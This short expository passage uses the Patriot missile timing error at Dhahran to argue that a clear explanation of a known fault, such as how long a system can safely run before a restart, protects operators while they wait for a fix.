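A good explanation can also protect a crew while it waits for a fix. Restarting the Patriot computer took about a minute and would have cleared the timing error at Dhahran. Four days before the attack, the Army had warned Patriot users about "very long run times", but it didn't tell them how long they could safely run the system.
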